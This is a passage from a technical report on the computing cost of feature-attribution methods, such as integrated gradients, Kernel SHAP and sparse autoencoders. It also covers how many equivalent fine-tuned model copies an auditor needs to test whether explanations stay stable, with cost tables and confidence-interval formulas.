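Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over many points between a neutral baseline, such as a list of zeros, and the input. A feature's score is its distance from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct total. With enough points, the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

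Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so 50 steps count as 150 calls and 300 steps as 900. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the usual straight path collects noisy gradients because it introduces every feature at once. Their curved path adds almost no computing, but they designed it for images.

The steps don't depend on each other, so a processor can work on many at once. This is probably why integrated gradients with 300 steps took only ten times as long as DeepLIFT, which needs a single backward pass, in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025). Integrated gradients took 0.45 seconds per short text snippet. It also did better than DeepLIFT on all four datasets, in tests that remove the highest-scoring words or keep only those. A more elaborate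 version, which follows a separate path for each word, took another ten times as long and helped only on texts of up to ten tokens.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives times for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. It also scores how well each method's top-ranked words preserve the model's output, and higher scores are better. The last column below multiplies the time by 100,000 to cover 1,000 texts on each of 100 copies of the model.

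| Method | Seconds per text | Score on film reviews | Hours for 100,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.735 | 9 |
| Input × gradient | 0.63 | 0.698 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 0.694 | 26 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 | 0.745 | 179 |
| Value zeroing | 45.2 | 0.721 | 1,256 |

Random scores reached 0.707 on these reviews, so input × gradient did slightly worse than chance, though it beat chance on a dataset of single sentences. Integrated gradients did best but took ten times as long as input × gradient. Value zeroing, which changes one token at a time and reruns the model, took seven times as long as integrated gradients and did worse. Reading off the attention weights, which show how strongly the model links each token to the others, took the least time and gave the second-best score. More computing therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation. An auditor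 should test a few methods on one copy before running any of them on a hundred.

These times also show that time estimates based on FLOP can be much too low. At the speed assumed for fine-tuning, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a forward and a backward pass over 500 tokens should take 0.06 seconds for a model of this size. The measured time was 0.63 seconds, about ten times as long. Slower hardware may explain part of the gap, but processing one text at a time also leaves much of a large processor idle.

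### Hiding words and running the model again

Another family of methods hides parts of the text and records how the output changes. They don't need access to the model's weights, so they also work on models available only as an online service.

The simplest version hides one word at a time, which takes n + 1 model calls for n words. It fails when words are redundant. If an article contains both "shameful" and "disgraceful", and either is enough for the label "opinion", hiding only one doesn't change the label, so both words score zero. Shapley values solve this by considering every subset of the words. "Shameful" then gets credit for the subsets in which "disgraceful" is already hidden, and each word gets half the credit.

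Running the model on every subset of n features takes 2ⁿ calls. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares this with three alternatives. The first runs the model each time the calculation needs a subset, even if the model has already run on that subset. The second hides one feature at a time. The third moves a window over the text and considers only subsets of the features inside it. The table shows the approximate number of calls each takes.

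| Method | Formula | 10 features | 20 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | n + 1 | 11 | 21 | 501 |
| Window of three | 2³ × (n − 2) | 64 | 144 | 3,984 |
| All subsets, reusing answers | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1 million | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| All subsets, without reuse | n × 2ⁿ | 10,240 | 21 million | 2 × 10¹⁵³ |

Naudot and colleagues timed the methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which was asked to name the likely disease from lists of four to ten symptoms. As expected from the formulas, the running time grew exponentially with list length for both methods that use all subsets and roughly linearly for the other two. They ran each list length only twice, and delays in the online service affected the times. When they hid one symptom at a time, the scores' similarity to the full Shapley values fluctuated considerably. The similarity was steadier with the window of three, which needed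 a small fraction of the calls required for all subsets.

When a language model writes text, it usually picks its words partly at random, so the same list of symptoms can produce different answers. Storing the first answer and reusing it makes the scores add up correctly, but Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. A stability test of a classifier can avoid the problem by reading the probability of each label directly.

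### Sampling the subsets

A real article has too many subsets of words to run the model on all of them, so methods usually sample some. The most common, Kernel SHAP, draws random subsets, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which words were present. The regression weights are the estimated Shapley values.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used this method to find which adjectives in an instruction change how well a model answers exam questions. It tested 100 adjectives on five models, with 285 questions and 200 random subsets per question, which took 285 × 200 = 57,000 calls per model. Two follow-up experiments on the position and combination of adjectives took another 228,000 calls per model, for a total of 1,425,000 across the five models.

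The calls take little computing if each answer is short. At 200 tokens per call, an H100 would need about an hour to process 57,000 calls to a model with 70 billion parameters. But two of the five models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before they answer. If such a model writes 2,000 tokens per call, the same number of calls takes at least eleven times as much computing. Naudot and colleagues also note that the computing required makes repeated calls to reasoning models difficult.

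Two hundred subsets are also few for 100 adjectives, since the regression has only two observations for each weight it estimates. Malmqvist considers this enough to detect the strongest adjectives but acknowledges that the estimates for the middle of the ranking are noisier. Malmqvist also describes the calls as necessary only once per model, because developers can reuse the results. The study's own check on a second set of questions makes this doubtful, because for each of the two models tested, the adjective rankings on the first and second sets were practically uncorrelated. Either the rankings depend on the task or they are largely sampling noise, and in both cases a new task needs new calls.

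### Fewer calls for long texts

The easiest way to reduce the number of model calls is to explain larger units. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores whole parts of a programming request, such as the task description or a constraint, instead of single tokens. If each paragraph of a ten-paragraph article is one unit, exact Shapley values need 1,024 calls, however long the paragraphs are. However, large units can hide disagreement in a stability test. Two copies of CamemBERT may give the same paragraph a high score, one because of its quotation marks and the other because of its political names.

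Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, keep the small units but use only the smallest and largest subsets. They measure what each feature adds when it is the only one present and what the model loses when only that feature is missing. They then average the two and divide any remainder equally among the features that had an effect. This takes 2n + 2 calls, or 1,002 for 500 tokens. The method scores the redundant adjectives correctly. For example, "shameful" adds 1 on its own and removing it changes nothing, so it scores one half. The scores equal the exact Shapley values if features interact only in pairs, and the method uses no random sampling. Hiraki and colleagues tested it on tables of data. It may work less well on text, because an article reduced to one word is unlike anything the model saw in training.

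Other methods try to find interactions between words, which matters for the objection that single-word scores may be too simple for CamemBERT. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations of words affect the output and searches for those instead of testing every pair or triple. It needs about 20,000 calls for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. When a combination of words matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. For the strongest combinations, more than 80% of the parts with one word fewer were also among the strongest. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so *ProxySPEX* trains a set of trees to imitate the model's outputs on partly hidden texts, then reads the important combinations from the trees.

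Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n model calls to explain a prediction on a text of n words. For 500 words, this is between 9,000 and 36,000 calls. With the same number of calls, their explanations predicted the model's output on partly hidden texts about 15 to 25% better than explanations that score words separately. This gain is useful for understanding one important decision, but producing thousands of explanations from each of a hundred copies of a model would take far too many calls.

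Training a second model to produce the explanations reduces computing time the most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes one for text classification, a version of BERT that learns from Shapley values computed in advance and then scores the words of a new text in a single pass. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar explainer for models that answer questions about images. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it took 0.13 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.3 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 200 calls and 23.4 seconds with 1,500. A score comparing the total influence of the text with that of the image correlated at 0.99 between the explainer and the 1,500-call version. This correlation doesn't show that the explainer's scores for single words were equally accurate.

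A stability test benefits much less from this speed. The explainer of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues takes as input the internal states of the model it explains. These states differ between copies, so each copy would probably need its own explainer. If training one takes 5,000 texts with 200 calls each, that is a million calls per copy, while explaining 1,000 texts directly takes only 200,000. Training one explainer for all the copies would spread this computation across them, but that explainer might learn mainly what the copies have in common and make them look more alike than they are.

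### A hundred copies with 70 billion parameters

Suppose an auditor has 100 equivalent copies of a model with 70 billion parameters and wants each to explain 1,000 texts of 500 tokens. Calling each copy once per text takes 2 × 70 billion parameters × 50 million tokens, or 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is 4.9 GPU-hours at the speed assumed for fine-tuning, and the other amounts of computing are multiples of this figure.

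| Method | Calls per text | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients or relevance propagation | 3 | 15 | $40 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 730 | $2,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 subsets | 200 | 970 | $2,700 |
| One word at a time | 501 | 2,400 | $6,700 |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | 900 | 4,400 | $12,000 |
| ESENSC | 1,002 | 4,900 | $13,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,500 subsets | 1,500 | 7,300 | $20,000 |
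| ProxySPEX, smallest budget | 9,000 | 44,000 | $120,000 |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget | 36,000 | 174,000 | $480,000 |

Fully fine-tuning 200 copies of the same model took 496 GPU-hours and cost $1,360. Gradient explanations add 3% to that, while Kernel SHAP with 200 subsets triples the total. Those 200 subsets are too few to score each of 500 tokens separately, because an ordinary regression needs at least as many observations as weights. The auditor would have to group the tokens, for example into 100 phrases of five tokens each.

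A simple condition shows when explaining a copy takes more computing than fine-tuning it. For a model with N parameters, each call takes 2N FLOP per token, and full fine-tuning takes 6N FLOP per training token. Explaining therefore takes more if

calls × 2N × explained tokens > 6N × training tokens

or, after dividing both sides by 2N,

calls × explained tokens > 3 × training tokens

The size of the model cancels out, so the threshold is the same for CamemBERT and for a model a thousand times larger. In the example, the auditor explains 500,000 tokens per copy and fine-tunes on 8.5 million, so the threshold is 51 calls per text. If only half of the fine-tuned copies pass the equivalence test, the threshold for the whole test rises to 102. The measured times for CamemBERT are consistent with the threshold for one copy. Relevance propagation took as much time as 25 calls, about half that threshold,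 and it ran for four minutes, half as long as fine-tuning.

Explaining 1,000 texts takes more computing than training once the method needs enough calls per text, and this threshold depends heavily on the amount of training text. With the 900 examples of Chen and colleagues, at 1,000 tokens each, the threshold is six calls. With a billion training tokens, it is 6,000. LoRA lowers it by up to a third. Deleting the hidden words instead of replacing them with a placeholder halves the average text length in Kernel SHAP, which doubles the threshold.

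Explanations from a method at the top of the table may not match those from the others. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that each method measures something slightly different, depending on what it treats as a missing word and what it compares the input with. A stability test therefore has to use one method throughout, and its result applies only to that method.

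Some explanations point to training examples instead of words, and these can take more computing than the fine-tuning. Most methods need a separate gradient for every training document, which is about as much work as one pass of training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) timed several methods on an A100, an older data-centre processor, and they took between 0.54 and 7.7 hours per 1,000 documents. At that rate, the 8,000 training articles would take between 4 and 62 hours for each copy. For Llama 3.1 8B, *DATE-LM* (2025) reports three hours on an A6000 for the simplest methods. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, move most of the work to a one-time simulation for each training example. Each pair of a training example and a new text then needs only two forward passes, but 8,000 articles and 1,000 texts would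 still need 16 million passes per copy. They tested the method only on a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits.

### When the explanation has its own seed

Kernel SHAP samples its subsets, so the explanations for two copies of a model may differ because of the copies or because of the sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* separates these causes with two seeds, one for training the model and one for part of the sampling in the explanation. Changing one seed while holding the other fixed shows how much each contributes.

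The study used tables of data on credit, income and diabetes. On the two small datasets, with fewer than 1,000 rows each, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than sampling did. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each, sampling changed them more. This is probably because models trained on more data resemble each other more, while the noise from sampling remains. The study did not fully control the random choice of subsets, so the split between the effects of retraining and sampling is approximate.

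The sampling noise was large enough to change the main reason given for a decision. For one type of neural network on the largest credit dataset, two explanations of the same prediction by the same model had different top features 43% of the time. The usual measure of distance between the scores barely reflected this, because several features had similar scores and small changes could reorder them.

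A stability test can correct for sampling noise by explaining some copies twice with different sampling seeds. If the noise is independent from one run to the next, then approximately

measured correlation between copies = true correlation × r

where r is the correlation between two explanations of the same copy. If r is 0.6, even copies that agree perfectly will appear to correlate at only 0.6, and a measured 0.3 means a true correlation of 0.5. Repeating the explanations for ten of the 100 copies adds 10% to the explaining cost, or about $270 in the example with 200 subsets.

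More samples would also reduce the noise, but halving the typical error takes four times as many calls. In the dual-seed study, explaining 9,000 cases with about 1,000 subsets each took 24 hours on one L40S server processor, and the researchers did this five times. It took so long partly because they filled in each hidden feature with values from 100 other people and averaged the results. Text classifiers can avoid this factor of 100 by using a placeholder for hidden words.

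Removing the randomness isn't always a good solution. When the study replaced the 100 random people with a fixed summary of the data, the explanations became much more repeatable, but on the largest credit dataset their top three features often differed from those obtained with all the training data. Gradients, relevance propagation and integrated gradients have no sampling seed in their standard forms, so r is 1. This is another reason to prefer them in a stability test, although they can still be inaccurate, as the film reviews show.

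### Learned dictionaries

Words may be the wrong units for explaining a language model, because the model works with internal states that combine many words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns thousands of features and expresses each state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. An explanation can name features such as "quoted speech" instead of individual quotation marks.

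The dictionary needs its own training, which also starts from random numbers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each for the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The dictionaries differed only in their starting values. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, but 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training, the share of these rarely reappearing features fell to about 8% and levelled off.

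The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Removing them barely affected how well the dictionary reproduced the model's states, and many of them represented word fragments or punctuation. Together they covered much the same part of the model's states in every run, so the dictionaries mostly divided the same information differently. But an explanation that names one of these features would probably change with a different seed, and punctuation features may be the ones that matter for a classifier that relies on quotation marks.

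An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the states less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred most often. This method lost little accuracy but requires training several dictionaries first.

Collecting the internal states is the main expense in a stability test. Each of the 96 dictionaries was trained on a billion tokens. Running that many tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters takes up to 97 GPU-hours, about 39 times as long as fine-tuning one copy in the example. Doing this for 100 copies would take up to 9,700 GPU-hours and cost about $27,000, before training any dictionaries. An auditor could instead train one dictionary on the pretrained model and use it for every copy, after checking that it still reproduces their states accurately.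 All the copies would then share the same list of features, but the auditor would still need a second dictionary, trained with a different seed, to find out which of those features can be trusted.

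## How many equivalent models does a stability test need?

The number depends on what the auditor wants to claim. Three or four equivalent models can be enough to show that explanations are unstable. Measuring the instability precisely, or showing that explanations are stable, takes between a few dozen and a few hundred. The auditor has to train more copies than that, because some will not be equivalent.

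### One score for many explanations

Loncour and colleagues scored stability by correlating each explanation with the mean of the others and averaging the correlations. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert introduced this score in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* and compared it with an older measure, the signal-to-noise ratio. In that ratio, the signal is how much the mean explanation varies from word to word, and the noise is how much a word's score varies from copy to copy, averaged over all words.

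Suppose two copies score the same four words, in one of two ways:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Mean | Correlation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Case B | 5, 2, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.12 |

The mean is the same in both cases, and the two scores for each word always differ by 2, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same too. But the copies rank the words identically in case A, while in case B they disagree even on the most important word. The correlation reflects this difference in ranking. It doesn't reflect the constant difference of 2 in case A, but that matters little to a reader who only wants to know which words counted most. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert recommend using the correlation to compare texts, models and settings, and plotting every word's scores to study a single text.

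Each explanation has to be left out of the mean it is compared with. Otherwise even random explanations would seem to agree, with a score of about 0.45 for five copies. Leaving it out doesn't make the score independent of the number of copies, however, because the mean of a few explanations is itself noisy. If every pair of explanations correlates at r, the expected correlation with the mean of k others is about

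r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

The less stable of the two texts in the first CamemBERT study had an r of about 0.15. Its score would be 0.25 with five copies, 0.30 with ten and 0.38 with a hundred. An auditor with five copies would therefore report less stable explanations than one with a hundred for the same classifier and text.

For 100 copies, comparing each explanation with their mean takes 100 correlations instead of the 4,950 needed to compare all pairs. The saving grows when researchers repeat the calculation for many texts and settings. Using the mean also makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. The 4,950 pairs come from only 100 copies, so treating them as independent measurements would make the result look far more precise than it is.

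### The interval around the score

Correlations can't exceed 1, so high ones bunch up just below it. To correct for this, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert convert each correlation with the Fisher transformation:

F = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This stretches the scale near 1 and −1, and the transformed values roughly follow a normal distribution. The interval of about 95% confidence extends 2σ/√m on either side of their average, where σ is their standard deviation. The inverse function, tanh, converts the average and both ends of the interval back into correlations.

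For example, suppose 100 copies have an average F of 0.55 and a σ of 0.3. The half-width is 2 × 0.3/10 = 0.06, so the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.61. Converting back gives a correlation of 0.50, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.54.

Solving for m gives the number of copies needed for a half-width h:

m = (2σ/h)²

| Half-width h | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 36 | 144 |
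| 0.05 | 36 | 144 | 576 |
| 0.025 | 144 | 576 | 2,304 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many copies. The table gives half-widths on the transformed scale, where 0.1 corresponds to about 0.075 for a correlation near 0.5 and 0.02 for one near 0.9. An auditor can estimate σ from a first batch of perhaps 20 copies and then calculate how many more to train. Longer texts make each correlation more precise, but they can't replace additional copies, because the copies may really differ and σ may not shrink.

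The intervals that Bogaert and colleagues published for CamemBERT follow the same law, although they calculated them differently, by repeatedly splitting the explanations into halves.

| Copies | Half-width, text 1 | Half-width, text 2 | Width relative to 200 copies | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 closest in accuracy | 0.071 | 0.061 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 100 closest | 0.087 | 0.074 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.41 |
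| 50 closest | 0.119 | 0.107 | 2.05 | 2 |

The interval for the 50 most accurate copies was only about 1.65 times as wide as the interval for all 200, probably because the explanations from those 50 were somewhat more alike. Halving the width of the 200-copy interval would take about 800 copies.

Far fewer repetitions can be enough when only the explanation method is random. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses the same interval formula for repeated explanations of a single model. For the ordinary methods, five runs gave nearly the same result as more runs, with a mild deviation on one dataset. Those runs don't include the variation from retraining, so they don't show how many model copies an auditor needs.

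### Copies lost to the equivalence test

The equivalence test that Bogaert and colleagues use permits accuracy gaps of up to about 1.2 percentage points when there are 1,000 test texts and accuracies are near 96%. With 10,000 texts, the limit falls to 0.4 points, so more copies fail.

Among their 200 copies, the accuracies of the 100 closest span 0.7 points, and those of the 50 closest span 0.3. A limit of 0.4 points would leave about 60 copies, so an auditor who wanted 100 would have to train about 330. The auditor might need fewer, because a larger test set also removes some of the chance differences between the measured accuracies.

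Besides omitting the textbook factor of two, the test's formula ignores the fact that all copies label the same texts. These two faults partly cancel. When two copies label the same texts, only the texts that exactly one of them gets right can tell them apart. If there are d such texts and one copy gets g more right than the other, the standard test for paired results gives

z = g/√d

Suppose one copy labels 966 of 1,000 texts correctly and the other 954, so g is 12. If their mistakes were unrelated, d would be about 77 and z would be 1.4, as in the textbook formula for separate samples. The published formula gives 1.9, as the paired test would if d were 38. Copies of one pretrained model probably share many mistakes, so the published formula may be more accurate than the textbook one. But if d were only 20, z would be 2.7 and the copies would not be equivalent. An auditor can count d from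 the accuracy check, which already shows which texts each copy labels correctly.

Some of the published p-values also don't follow from the formula:

| Group | Gap in points | Published p-value | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 closest | 1.4 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 100 closest | 0.7 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| 150 most accurate | 1.6 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| 100 most accurate | 1.2 | 0.323 | 0.026 |
| 50 most accurate | 0.9 | 0.562 | 0.070 |

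Bogaert and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.025 as a significant difference. The 150 most accurate copies are equivalent according to the published figures, but not according to the recalculated ones. The 100 most accurate copies still pass narrowly with the recalculated figures, so the decision to work with 100 copies remains justified.

Comparing the best copy with the worst also makes the test stricter as the group grows, because larger groups contain more extreme results by chance. If 200 equally good copies were each tested on their own 1,000 articles, the best and worst would typically differ by about 3.6 percentage points in accuracy, close to the observed 3.5. The copies were all tested on the same articles, which reduces the variation due to chance, so some of the differences are probably real. Even so, the test may reject copies that scored lower only by chance. With only 100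 texts, the test can be too lenient, because copies almost four points apart would count as equivalent. An auditor could avoid both problems by deciding in advance how large a difference in accuracy matters.

A plan based on a small first batch of models may overestimate how many will qualify as equivalent. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 small neural networks, counted how many came within a fixed margin of the best, and repeated the count on random subsets. The share within the margin typically differed from the full group's share by 14 percentage points for subsets of ten models and by three points for subsets of 50. One likely reason is that the best of ten models is usually worse than the best of 100, so a larger share of the others comes close to it.

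Using more copies also leaves fewer concordant texts, which are those that every copy labels the same way. If 1% of copies would give a text the other label, the probability that the text is concordant is 78% with 25 copies, 37% with 100 and 13% with 200. A stability test with many copies therefore mainly covers the clearest texts. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep nearly concordant texts by analysing the explanations for each label separately.

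### What four reruns can prove

With only a few copies, even a very large effect gives weak statistical evidence. Chen and colleagues proved this while asking whether fine-tuning changes a model's internal graph more than a new seed does. They measured the distance between two graphs as the share of their strongest connections that appear in only one of them.

Four LoRA runs on Qwen3-1.7B, which differed only in their seed, were between 0.034 and 0.038 apart. Their distances from the original model were between 0.057 and 0.062. This difference is many times the variation among the runs, yet four runs can't establish it with a p-value below 1/5. In general, k runs can't do better than

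p = 1/(k + 1)

Suppose fine-tuning has no effect beyond the usual variation between runs, so that the original model is like one more run. Each of the k + 1 models is then equally likely to be the odd one out, meaning that it is farther from every other model than those others are from each other. Two models can't both be the odd one out, because each would have to be farther than the other from any third model. The probability that the original model is the odd one out is therefore at most 1/(k + 1).

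Reaching a p-value of 5% takes 19 runs, and reaching 1% takes 99. Four runs give six pairwise distances and 20 runs give 190, but the lowest possible p-value depends only on the number of runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 models. All 20 were farther from the original model than any two were from each other, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21, or 4.8%. The distances between runs ranged from 0.030 to 0.039, so the first four runs had understated the variation.

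Four runs can also produce misleading patterns. Another training method, DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. With DPO, the number of runs that stood out seemed at first to rise with longer training, from none to two to all four. When the researchers rebuilt the graphs on one type of processor, the numbers became three, one and three, so the researchers withdrew the finding.

Comparing two training recipes takes fewer runs. Chen and colleagues trained four copies of a model with ordinary fine-tuning and four with DPO, all for the same number of steps. Every ordinarily fine-tuned copy moved farther from the original model than any DPO copy. Of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, only two separate the runs completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

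The proof assumes that the original model is interchangeable with the runs, which Chen and colleagues admit is not literally true, since every run starts from it. The assumption fits an auditor's question better, because a deployed model is one run of its training recipe and so is interchangeable with reruns unless the developer picked it for its accuracy or explanations. The proof also works for any symmetric measure of similarity, including the correlation between two explanations. An auditor who suspects that a deployed model's explanation is unusual therefore needs at least 19 reruns to show it at the 5% level by this test. Four reruns would not be enough, however much the explanation differed from theirs.

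### When every copy agrees

An auditor may also want to show that explanations are stable. If all 59 copies tested give the same word the highest score, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all possible copies would score another word highest. If 5% did, the probability of finding none of them among 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

| Copies that all agree | Dissent could still be as high as |
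|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one copy's explanation differs from the rest, the auditor needs 93 copies in total to support the same 5% limit. The auditor has to define what counts as disagreement before looking at the explanations, for example a different top word or a correlation below 0.5 with the mean. Otherwise the auditor could easily choose a definition under which all the copies agree.

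Finding instability takes far fewer copies. If a third of all copies would yield a different main reason, a random sample of eight has a 96% chance of including at least one such copy. Three copies of CamemBERT were enough for the article about the parliamentary motion.

The 5% limit applies to one text. To make the claim for 1,000 texts with the same overall confidence, the auditor needs 194 copies that agree on every text. The number of copies needed grows slowly with the number of texts because each additional copy reduces the chance of missing a disagreement by another 5%.

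| Claim | Equivalent copies | Copies to train if half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two recipes differ, at the 5% level | 4 of each | 8 of each |
| The deployed model is the odd one out, at the 5% level | 19 | 38 |
| Average correlation to within 0.1, if σ = 0.3 | 36 | 72 |
| Fewer than 5% of copies dissent on one text | 59 | 118 |
| Average correlation to within 0.05, if σ = 0.3 | 144 | 288 |
| Fewer than 5% dissent on each of 1,000 texts | 194 | 388 |

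Fully fine-tuning 388 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset the size of the news-or-opinion corpus would cost about $300 at the assumed prices, plus the cost of explaining the copies' predictions.

### What changes the number

An auditor can't simply adopt the number of copies from a study of another task. Loncour and colleagues compared three influences on the stability of explanations and found that the task had the largest effect, followed by the class of the text and then word order. A few copies give a narrow interval when the explanations are nearly identical, as with the sentences about John and James. The press articles need more copies, and news and opinion texts may need different numbers.

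Comparing two tasks requires more copies than roughly measuring either one. With a σ of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.2 on the transformed scale takes at least 18 copies per task, and a difference of 0.1 takes at least 72. Loncour and colleagues used 100 equivalent copies for each version of their sentences, which helps explain how they could detect the small effect of shuffling the words.

The number of models needed also depends on how many weights are trained. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert found that CamemBERT's explanations varied much less when they froze the pretrained layers and trained only the output layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. For one short text, they kept only the seven highest-scoring words of each explanation. The 100 frozen copies chose from ten different words, while the fully fine-tuned copies together chose most of the words in the text. Training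 only the output layer would reduce the number of models a stability test needs, but the result would apply to a different classifier from the fully fine-tuned one.

An auditor may want to know the average explanation rather than how much single ones vary. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that, on synthetic data with 20 features, averaging about 25 models reduced the variation of an attribution to nearly 1% of its size. A language model would probably need many more. If a word's score typically varies by as much as its average, averaging 100 copies still leaves a variation of 10% of that average. The copies should all explain the same texts, because using different texts adds instability. Across 50 seeds in the same paper, the ranking was unstable for 37% of feature pairs when each seed had its own test set, but only for 23% when the test set was fixed.

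The choice of what to randomise affects both the number of equivalent models and how much they differ. Apicella and colleagues varied the initial weights, the data order and the dropout separately, then all three together. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets and a larger type of network on two image datasets. On the tabular datasets, changing the initial weights usually produced the widest range of accuracies, so fewer models came close to the best one. Those that did also differed more in their predictions and attributions. Changing only the data order or the dropout left more models close to the best one, but they were more alike. On the image datasets, the three sources of randomness differed little in their effects.

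An auditor who fixed the initial weights might therefore need to train fewer copies, but would probably underestimate the instability. If the result for tabular data also holds for language models, it is another reason to expect that testing copies of a single pretrained model underestimates the instability.

### Can a small but varied set replace a large one?

Some evidence suggests that the variety of models matters more than their number, although it concerns predictions rather than explanations. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as on average. They propose doing this with a conflict ratio, the share of similarly accurate models whose prediction for a person differs from the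 majority's. It ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split.

Researchers studied how many models a stability test needs by using decision trees, because an existing algorithm can list the entire Rashomon set for them under certain restrictions. On a dataset about reoffending, that set contained more than two million trees, and 52% of people received conflicting predictions from it. A sample of 500 trees revealed conflicts for 48% of people.

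In another experiment, they created artificial data in which the correct label was a coin toss for half of the cases. They trained 10,000 trees on the same data with different settings and seeds, and 200 trees on random samples of the data. The 200 trees identified the uncertain cases much better than the 10,000. The researchers accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. This margin is far looser than the one in the CamemBERT study, which makes disagreement easier to find. But varying the data had a similar benefit when they used other kinds of models and margins of two points.

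Frohnapfel and colleagues did not test explanations, and the result may not fully apply to them because explanations can differ in more ways than yes-or-no predictions. If 30% of models give one answer about a person and the rest give the other, a sample of ten models has a 97% chance of including both answers. But if ten different words are each the top word for 10% of models, a sample of ten will reveal only six or seven of those words on average.

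A small set is more likely to be enough for measuring average agreement. On image data, Apicella and colleagues found that the overlap between attributions hardly changed when they widened the accuracy margin to include many more models. This fits the interval formula, which implies that a few dozen copies give a usable average. But even a varied small set can't rule out rare explanations, because they may occur only in copies that nobody trained.

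Two models can make the same predictions and still have different explanations. Apicella and colleagues compared attributions only where two models predicted the same class, and found that the models gave weight to different features.

Giving each copy a different sample of the articles adds no computing, because the auditor has to train every copy anyway. But if the explanations then differ, the cause may be the seed or the sample. To separate the two, the auditor can train one group of copies on the same articles with different seeds, and another group with both the seeds and the articles varied. The difference between the groups shows how much the choice of articles adds to the variation in explanations.

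## Can cheaper methods replace retraining?

Retraining takes up most of the computing in many stability tests, and several research groups have developed methods to avoid it. These methods predict fairly well which labels would change after retraining. There is much less evidence on whether they can predict changes in explanations, and most of it is unfavourable. They also save less computing than the published speedups suggest, because the auditor still has to explain every model's predictions.

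### Altering one trained model

Dropout normally switches off random units during training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* applies it after training, removing a small random share of the model's units and counting the result as a new model. Gaussian dropout, a gentler version, multiplies the weights by random numbers close to 1. An auditor can create hundreds of altered models this way, measure their losses, and keep those within the margin ε, which by definition belong to the Rashomon set.

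The dropout rate controls how many survive. The paper proves this for ridge regression with uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squares add up to 1. An altered model then stays within the margin with a probability of at least

1 − (1 + λ)pM/ε

where p is the dropout rate, λ the strength of the penalty and M an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. If M is 1, λ is negligible and ε is 0.1, a dropout rate of 1% gives at least 90%. For neural networks, the proven limit on the rise in loss grows exponentially with the number of layers. It says little about a deep model, so the auditor has to measure the loss directly.

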